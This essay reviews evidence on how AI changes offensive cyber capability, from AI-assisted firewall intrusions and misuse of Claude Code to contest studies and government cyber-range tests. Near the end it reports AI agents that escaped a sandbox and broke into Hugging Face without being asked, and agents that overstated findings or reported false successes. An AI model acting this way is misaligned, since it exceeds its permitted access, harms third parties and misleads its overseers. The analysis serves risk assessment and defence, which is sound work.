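Investigators can't test real attackers' skill, so they have to infer it from what the attackers leave behind. Amazon had an unusually good view of one attacker because they had stored plans, stolen data and source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how this Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026.

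The devices were FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network. The attacker scanned the internet for their login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. Logging in gave the attacker access to the firewall's settings, which contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. In several organisations the attacker then took over Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network, and looked for the backups. AWS regards this as possible preparation for ransomware.

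AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium, citing several kinds of evidence, including code that had pointless comments and a crude structure and failed in unusual cases. These flaws are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but a skilled attacker in a hurry could have used it too. The attacker also carelessly left the server open, but skilled people make such mistakes as well.

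The attacker's own notes are more convincing. They record repeated failures against systems that were patched or had the necessary connections closed. AWS found that the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, fix a failed attack or improvise when conditions differed from the AI's plan. When a target was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

AI's contribution is less clear. Trying common passwords on an exposed login page doesn't require AI, and the campaign didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker also used free, publicly available tools to scan networks and steal passwords. AI supplied step-by-step plans and many scripts, including ones that decrypted and organised the stolen settings. In one case the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach more of its machines.

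AWS believes an operation this large would previously have needed a bigger and more skilled team. That seems plausible given the amount of custom software involved, but there is no similar attacker without AI for comparison. The attacker could already run standard hacking tools, so they were probably above the novice level. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* calls the attacker "low-skilled", omitting the "medium" in Amazon's assessment. AWS attributes the attacker's advantage to efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical skill. The case is strong evidence that AI helped a mediocre attacker hit more easy targets, but much weaker evidence that it turned somebody harmless into an attacker.

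An earlier case from Anthropic is even harder to classify. In August 2025 the company reported that someone had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for a "vibe hacking" extortion campaign, according to CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam not cybercrime study*. "Vibe hacking" means describing what you want in ordinary language and letting the AI work out how to do it. The campaign hit 17 organisations, which suggests that one person with an agent can do the work of several. But a professional could have used the agent in the same way, so the number of victims is weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

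Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a much larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (560) had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network (lateral movement).

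Anthropic says that techniques used after a break-in once required technical knowledge, and that AI can now carry them out for less sophisticated actors. It found that the least-skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because using a technique with AI's help doesn't mean it worked, and there are no figures from before AI for comparison. Ready-made attack tools combine many techniques, so unskilled attackers might have used nearly as many ten years ago.

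Anthropic also rated the accounts by risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic calls this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but it could also mean that skilled criminals started using Claude or that Anthropic got better at catching them. The mix of accounts in the sample might have changed too, since it included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) covers the same analysis under a headline that goes further than the data, since Anthropic counted what people used its models for and didn't estimate how many low-skilled users had completed an advanced attack.

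### What unskilled criminals already had

Criminals' discussions suggest that AI had done little for beginners by early 2026. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little evidence that people were using it to overcome a lack of skill. Most of the people who benefited from AI coding tools were already skilled and used the tools for ordinary programming jobs such as checking for errors.

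The main reason is that low-skilled criminals already had ready-made scripts and exploits, which they found more useful than asking an AI to write new ones. Many didn't need to run attacks themselves because they could pay for them as a service. Hughes and colleagues describe how, since the 2000s, specialists have divided up the stages of cybercrime and automated some of them so thoroughly that low-paid workers with almost no technical skill can operate the tools.

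Newcomers to the forums valued the friendships and sense of belonging, which a chatbot couldn't offer, as much as the technical knowledge. Hughes and colleagues therefore think others have exaggerated the role of AI as a hacking instructor. One forum user, quoted in Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed study finds* (2026), advised beginners to learn programming by themselves before expecting any real benefit from AI. Models sold specifically for crime also seem to have disappointed people. CoinGeek reports that the developer of one well-known service eventually admitted it was a marketing strategy.

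Forum posts are an imperfect guide. Someone who profits from using AI has good reason to keep quiet about it, and a beginner who gets all the help they need from a chatbot may never join a forum. Hughes and colleagues also excluded organised crime groups and states. They attribute part of their result to the models' safeguards, so that result could change if capable models without safeguards become easy to get.

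Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, now expects AI to help unskilled people carry out attacks. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025), he was "not worried" overall and said that early attempts to have AI break into a network by itself had produced poor results. By July 2026 he was more concerned about the advice AI gives people. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) calls modern AI systems "in effect, a universal adviser" for people who want to do harm, and predicts that models without safeguards will circulate from person to person, as script kiddies' tools do.

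Schneier also claims that smaller open models are already as good as the leading commercial ones, but AISI estimates that they lag by some months in cyber capability. Even with that lag, his prediction could come true within a year.

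## Evidence that AI speeds up skilled operators

To measure expert acceleration, researchers could recruit professional attackers, randomly give some of them AI, and set them all the same operation. They would record the hours each person worked, whether the attack succeeded and how much of it a defender could have noticed. There seems to be no published trial of this kind. Aguirre and colleagues randomised access to AI in the RAND trial, but they studied attackers below expert level.

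The closest available evidence is indirect and mixed. In a small experiment on analysing software, experts gained almost nothing from AI. In a hacking contest, the best teams with AI solved challenges about four times as fast as the best teams without it. Neither result shows how much faster a skilled attacker could complete a whole operation.

Trials with professionals are feasible, at least for defensive work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft experiment on analysts who sort suspicious emails reported by users. Analysts with an AI agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their own work as the control group did, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. The first measure is a good one because it counts only the analysts' time and only correct results. But Microsoft sells the agent, the 6.5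 figure is the best case, and sorting emails is one repeated task, while an attack consists of many different ones.

### Experts analysing software

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a randomised test of skilled people. It covers reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to understand malware.

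The 48 participants, half of them self-described experts and half novices, each analysed two programs of similar difficulty. They had AI help with one, chosen at random. For each program, they explained in writing how someone could get at its secret data. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken, so their measure covers both speed and quality.

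Novices scored 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a 98% improvement before rounding. The paper also gives their unaided rate as 0.06, perhaps because that figure includes some assisted work. The gain would be much smaller if 0.06 were right. The experts' average rose only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, but with just 24 experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

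The details suggest why the experts gained so little. The AI correctly named standard algorithms, such as common encryption methods, 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, and participants got through those parts of the program up to 2.4 times faster. On the rest of the code, it did no better than people. Experts with AI had more notes and labels on the code, but the ones the AI wrote did not correlate with how well the experts understood the program. Some experts lost time on nonexistent vulnerabilities that the AI reported.

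The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants mostly asked about one piece of code at a time and couldn't run the program. The experiment is decent evidence that chatbots of that generation didn't help experts much with reading code, but an expert in 2026 can give the whole program to an agent. Wan and colleagues had a similar result with Llama 3 in 2024, and one expert in their study complained that the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be".

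Some studies compare AI agents with professionals, which helps show whether an agent could replace an expert on a task, but not how much time an expert saves by using one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested both on a university's live network and found that its agent did well against the professionals at a fraction of the cost. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) makes a similar comparison in reverse engineering, using Basque and colleagues' participants as the human reference.

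### The NeuroGrid contest

The largest dataset comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. In November 2025 it ran NeuroGrid, a three-day CTF contest with 36 challenges in nine subject areas. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to without | Speed with AI, relative to without |
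|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrinks towards the top of the ranking, where human teams were already solving many of the challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams' speed advantage, however, grows towards the top. Hack The Box calculated it from the median time each challenge took the teams that solved it.

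A team that solves a challenge four times as fast doesn't necessarily solve four times as many, and among the top 5%, the AI teams' solve rate was less than twice as high. The publicity could easily mislead readers about this. In a press release, Hack The Box (2026) wrote that AI enabled "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams", and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) similarly reported the 1.4 as extra tasks completed.

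Even as a measure of speed, the 4.1 figure is weak evidence of expert acceleration. Solve time doesn't measure human labour, because an AI team's agents can work on many challenges at once while its members sleep. The report doesn't specify when the clock started for each challenge. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, the figure also depends on only six AI teams. And because Hack The Box selected the elite teams by their results, a team could have reached the top through its members' skill or because it had a good agent.

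Teams also chose whether to use AI. People who already know how to build and run agents probably differ in other ways from people who enter a contest without them, so some of the gap might have existed without AI. The company also has a commercial interest, since it advises security chiefs to spend more on the kind of training it sells.

In at least one successful AI team, people did little of the hacking. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering an agent that came fifth and calls the human role "purely supervisory". This meant starting the agents, noticing when they stopped and encouraging them to try something else when they gave up, although 0ca worked more interactively on 5 of the 30 challenges listed as solved. The result is closer to a test of how well an agent works with occasional prodding than a test of professionals assisted by AI, which is how Hack The Box presents such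 teams.

Weaker teams may have lost time by using AI. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box's own briefing doesn't include this figure, and its claim of speed and efficiency gains of 1.4 to 1.7 times "across all levels of seniority" contradicts the reported slowdown among the weakest teams.

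Hack The Box's 2026 contest had the same self-selection problem. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the 2026 contest, compared with 26 hours in 2024. The challenges, the participants and their tools all changed between those contests, and the company's data don't show how much each change contributed to the faster solves.

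### How people worked with AI in a live contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what people do with AI. The study took place during a 24-hour contest on a university campus, which the researchers ran with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got access to Claude models through an assistant. The researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages. Most participants were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three counted as experts. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saved anyone, but it does help explain why some participants got more out of AI than others.

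Before the contest, most participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the AI suggested a command, users typically ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the chats and thought many users were merely passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

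People with more experience using AI for security challenges wrote better prompts. They succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for people with little experience. Better prompts may not explain the whole difference, because people who have solved many challenges with AI have probably learned some hacking too.

Knowledge of hacking helped because skilled users told the AI what they suspected and gave it the relevant output and error messages. For example, one high-scoring team pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Users with less knowledge left out such details and then followed the AI down dead ends. Some kept asking it to solve the same challenge, which worked only 13% of the time.

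The researchers also ran 12 agent set-ups on the same challenges, using the same models the participants had. The best scored 4,900 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. It may have done better than most of the teams partly because nobody had to write its prompts or paste in its results.

The agent's developers then went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional human help. It solved two more, which brought it to 5,700 points and first place. In one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its computer didn't have. It solved the challenge after a person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it inspect more of the program.

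This is what a very large expert acceleration might look like, with an agent doing nearly all the work and an expert supplying a few minutes of judgement. But Tang and colleagues didn't report how long the help took or how long the expert would have needed alone, so nobody can calculate the speed-up. The developers also knew in advance which challenges needed their attention, whereas in a real operation an expert might have to watch the agent for hours to notice where it was stuck.

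### When AI levels skill and when it rewards it

Basque and colleagues found a large gain for novices and almost none for experts, and RAND found weaker signs of the same pattern. In NeuroGrid and on the campus, the people who knew most seemed to benefit most from AI. Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Experts who already solve most challenges have much less room than novices to improve their solve rate, but they can still get faster.

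How much AI speeds up an operator also depends on how quickly they can check its work. Suppose a task takes an expert 60 minutes by hand and a novice 120, and an AI produces an answer in 5 minutes that is right half the time. If the expert can check the answer in 5 minutes and does the task by hand when it is wrong, the average time with AI is 5 + 5 + 30 = 40 minutes, which is 1.5 times faster. If the novice needs 75 minutes to check the answer, the average is 5 + 75 + 60 = 140 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. If the AI were always right and nobody needed to check, both would finish in 5 minutes despite their difference in skill, and the novice's speedup (24 times) would be twice the expert's (12 times).

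AI should narrow the gap between beginners and experts on tasks where its answers are reliable or easy to check, such as recognising a standard algorithm. It should help experts more when the user has to choose a direction or notice a mistake. In a CTF contest, the final answer is easy to check, but a beginner may still spend hours on an approach that an expert would quickly abandon. As models make fewer mistakes, the gap should narrow on more individual tasks. RAND's result fits this explanation but is too uncertain to confirm it.

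### Finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it

Specialists who look for unknown flaws in software have had successes with AI. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Heelan selected the code for the model to read, told it which type of flaw to look for, and explained how the software worked and what an attacker might do. He ran the same prompt 100 times because o3 was unreliable. Happe reports that 8 of the runs correctly identified a vulnerability.

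A beginner would have struggled to write Heelan's instructions or to tell the few correct reports from the rest. The case shows an expert getting useful work out of a model, but it doesn't measure acceleration, because there is no record of how long he would have needed without the model.

Google's security researchers worked with Google DeepMind on an AI agent called Big Sleep, which found an exploitable flaw in the database software SQLite in 2024. Google also used AI to write and debug the small test programs needed for fuzzing, an automated bug-hunting technique. By November 2024 this had helped to find 26 vulnerabilities. Writing those test programs is slow, skilled work, so the AI probably saved experts time. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the time savings may now be much larger.

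An attacker still has a lot to do after finding a flaw. The flaw might only crash the program, or sit in code that no outsider can reach. Building an exploit means turning the flaw into a reliable way to take control, usually despite protections designed to prevent that. An exploit that works one time in ten and crashes the server the other nine could ruin a spying operation. To use the exploit, the attacker has to find a victim running the vulnerable version, avoid detection and know what to do once inside. Defenders can often fix a flaw without building an exploit for it.

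Tests of models working alone provide some evidence about exploit building. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on private challenges that involve finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. On the hard challenges, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 but reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular changed its harnesses over that period, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole rise. An expert with such a model could presumably skip some of the work, but Irregular didn't test experts.

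Evidence about use in real operations is thinner. Happe reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about misuse of their models up to mid-2025. In those reports, attackers, including groups believed to work for states, used AI to speed up and improve existing work, such as gathering information and debugging malicious software, not to invent new methods. This supports expert acceleration better than any claim that AI gave professionals new abilities, although the companies couldn't measure how long the attackers' work took.

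### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose an operation takes an expert 100 hours, including 30 hours to write an exploit. If AI makes exploit writing ten times faster, it takes 3 hours and the whole operation takes 73, a gain of 1.37 times. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the acceleration is:

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

| Change to the 100-hour operation | New total | Acceleration |
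|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing is 10 times faster | 73 hours | 1.37 times |
| Exploit writing takes no time at all | 70 hours | 1.43 times |
| Exploit writing is 10 times faster, but the expert spends 10 hours checking the result | 83 hours | 1.20 times |
| Exploit writing is 10 times faster and everything else is twice as fast | 38 hours | 2.63 times |

Making the AI even better at exploits barely helps, because the other 70 hours remain. A modest improvement across the rest of the operation would save much more time. Even if NeuroGrid's figure of 4.1 truly measured how much AI speeds up experts on technical puzzles, applying it to 30 of the 100 hours would make the operation only about 1.3 times faster.

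The bottleneck depends on the attacker. There seem to be no published measurements of how many hours skilled attackers spend on each stage, so any division of the 100 hours is a guess. The ransomware group attacking the accountancy firm might write no exploits, since it can get in with a false invoice or a stolen password. Its skilled members would spend their time exploring the network and finding the backups, then negotiating the ransom and laundering the money.

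AI could save more time on exploring a network than on exploits. Happe argues that much of this exploration is pattern-matching, partly because company networks resemble one another, and that pattern-matching suits language models. According to industry studies he cites, over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their accounts with Active Directory. An attacker or an AI that has learned the common mistakes in one such network can look for them in the next.

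A state team attacking a well-defended target, by contrast, might need an exploit for an unknown flaw and spend most of its time finding and testing one. If that work takes 80 of the 100 hours, speeding it up tenfold cuts the total to 28 hours, making the operation 3.6 times faster. The same model could therefore be far more useful to a state team than to a criminal group that relies on stolen passwords.

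Human judgement becomes the bottleneck once AI does most of the technical work. An agent largely carried out the 2025 espionage campaign, but Irregular notes that people still chose the targets, made the key decisions and checked the AI's output, which sometimes described vulnerabilities that didn't exist. More reliable models would need less checking, but choosing a target can still take long thought because it depends on what the team wants and which risks it will accept.

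Attackers also have to wait during an operation, for instance for a bookkeeper to open a malicious invoice. AI doesn't shorten the wait, but the attackers can use the time to work on another target. A group that cuts its labour from 100 hours to 73 per attack might therefore still take as many weeks over each victim, but carry out 37% more attacks a year with the same staff.

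## Evidence that AI can run attacks without humans

An AI system that could carry out attacks alone would let a group run more attacks than its experts have time for. Researchers have looked for this ability in isolated tasks, simulated attacks and real attacks. By May 2026 leading models were completing nearly all of AISI's longest isolated tasks, and by December two models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security settings but no security team. Real attacks are harder to interpret, because spies and criminals who used AI agents still did some of the work themselves, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026 without being asked to.

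### Isolated tasks

AISI tracks how long a task a model can complete by itself, where length means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. It timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

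In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months or faster, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months would multiply the length by 2.8 in a year, and doubling every 4.7 months would multiply it by almost six. The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods. The data for the November estimate went back to early 2023, when models could complete only tasks of less than ten minutes. The data for the February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

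Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI doesn't know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculates for software engineering tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit.

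AISI's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the newest models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A perfect record on six tasks is weak evidence of 80% reliability. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a one in twenty chance of solving all six.

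The measure also understates what the models can do. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness, so it can compare models over time. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length for them.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and can easily do some that people find hard. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, even with 50 million tokens. This was still a large advance, since no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

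All these tasks are self-contained, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. If an attack consisted of five tasks in a row and a model had an 80% chance of completing each, it would complete the whole attack only about 33% of the time. An agent could do much better than that if it noticed its failures and tried again, or worse if it misread the situation early on and based everything afterwards on the error. Researchers can only find out how well an agent would do by testing it on the whole sequence.

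### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to steal passwords, move between machines in four parts of the network and reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program.

The original evaluation used a basic harness, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as a standard ReAct agent. In this setup, the model writes its reasoning, runs a command, reads the output and repeats. The agent had Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools, and some extra security software. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model can process that much text at once, so the harness condensed earlier work during the attempt.

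The table gives AISI's results on The Last Ones and two other ranges. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the newer range without a planted route.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
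| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as reliable as the older one. The results still show that a model can finish the range, which none had done before. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

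Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos Preview was less special, but AI in general is more worrying, because two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other.

A failed attempt may only mean that the model had too few tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reports that each tenfold increase in tokens let models complete roughly the same number of extra steps, with no sign of levelling off. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit.

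The step counts also don't show why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that such results don't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Most importantly, The Last Ones has no active defenders. The range also has no defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The builders put weaknesses there for the agent to find, and the agent starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

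Defenders could make a large difference even if they rarely noticed any single step. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the agent out, an agent that performed every step perfectly would reach the end only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it would get there 72% of the time. An agent that made many noisy attempts at each step would do worse. With nobody opposing it, an agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) took over both of the practice networks it attacked, so undefended practice networks may no longer be hard enough to show which of two strong agents is better.

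### A harder range

AISI built Zero Energy because models had started to beat its easier ranges. The work took five months, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

The agents started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. AISI told them only to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's main administrator account. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is better evidence of autonomy than a solution to The Last Ones, because an agent can't succeed here just by recognising a planted weakness.

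Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also stronger evidence than six in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times. That figure applies only to this network and starting position. AISI plans to test agents from both inside and outside the next version of the network, which should show whether they can get in without the head start the set-up error gave them.

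The network was also easier to attack than a modern one in some ways. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' systems, the network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that makes many organisations vulnerable, though these differences didn't necessarily make it easier to attack.

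In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. But he warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, meaning one with tightened security settings, or that it could evade a capable security team.

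Both of Haigh's statements are reasonable because organisations differ. A bank has people who investigate alarms, and the Zero Energy result doesn't show that an agent could get past them. The accountancy firm of twenty staff probably has nobody watching, so the absence of defenders is realistic there. An agent would still have to get in from outside and deal with whatever cloud services the firm uses.

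Another tester, Irregular, got a less alarming result with one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since the targets differed and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. On Irregular's individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. An agent that gets much better at breaking in but not at evading detection would improve most on ranges where nobody is monitoring for intruders.

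A company's risk label may not distinguish an isolated task from a whole attack either. Under OpenAI's current definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level. That statement alone doesn't make clear whether OpenAI was worried about exploits, whole attacks or both.

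### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real case is the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which suspected Chinese state hackers used its coding agent, Claude Code. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and broke into several. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025) says the era of "fully autonomous" attacks has arrived, but it also reports Anthropic's estimate that AI automated 80–90% of the operation.

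An operation in which people do 10–20% of the work isn't autonomous under the definition used here. It could be a very large expert acceleration, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how large, because it measures the share of tactical operations rather than hours. The total includes both scans that an expert could start in a minute and work that would have taken an expert a day.

The campaign may also have depended on the work people did. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have login details that didn't work, so people had to check its output. Without those checks, the agent might have wasted time on useless login details, or it might have noticed the mistake itself within minutes. To find out, somebody would have to run a similar attack without human help and compare the results.

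The low number of break-ins is also hard to interpret. Only several of about 30 attempts succeeded, but professional spies also fail often, and there is no similar campaign without AI to compare this one with. The failures could have come from the agent's mistakes, good defences, or Anthropic's intervention.

In *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, Paganini (2025) argued that the operation was "hybrid" because people designed the campaign, set its objectives, monitored the results and made every strategic decision. The monitoring and the decisions made along the way count against autonomy. Some of the other points don't, since a person can set the objective of an autonomous attack.

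Paganini's account of the facts is less reliable. He describes simulated operations and an AI system trained specifically for offence, but the reported campaign had real victims and the attackers used a general coding agent. These errors don't affect his main conclusion, which follows from Anthropic's own estimate that people did part of the work. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to him publicly.

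### Criminals with agent software

The International AI Safety Report stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, but attackers have come closer since. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free agent framework whose developer said it was for authorised security testing. Its agents turn a user's plain-language objective into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from an outside company. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that attackers had used it since at least August, with "minimal human input", and that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

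This is stronger evidence of autonomy than the 2025 campaign, but "minimal" still allows for some human involvement, and attackers have more to do after gaining privileged access. The FBI did cite attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers went on to steal personal data about roughly 67,000 people. The theft shows that the campaign worked, but not how often a person stepped in.

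Some reports overstated ARTEX's results. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that attackers who compromised one backup service gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* explains that the figure counts systems where the attackers tried to sign in, not confirmed breaches.

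Amazon recorded what seemed to be ARTEX agents at work on its decoy systems, but couldn't verify the successes that the agents reported elsewhere. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so an investigator who finds an attacker's logs needs confirmation from the victims before counting the attacks as successful.

Journalists also use looser terms. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. That term could describe an attack in which an agent did nearly everything or one in which a person asked a chatbot to fix a script.

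### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure on 22 July. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this was one of several recent incidents in which the only instruction people had given the AI systems was to complete a cybersecurity test.

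This attack shows that AI agents can break into at least one real company without human guidance, which the espionage campaign doesn't show. But it isn't an example of a criminal giving an agent an objective and getting the desired result. The agents had much more freedom than a criminal's agent would have, because they could pick whichever target seemed useful for the test. A ransomware group needs an agent that can break into a firm worth extorting, find the backups and stay hidden until it has encrypted the files.

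The intrusion is better evidence about a different risk, that agents may attack when nobody wants them to. The number of such attacks depends on how often people run agents, how often an agent attempts an attack it wasn't asked to make, and how often the attempt succeeds, rather than on the number of criminals. For example, if companies ran agents 10 million times, one run in 100,000 led to an attempt, and half the attempts succeeded, there would be 50 unwanted break-ins.

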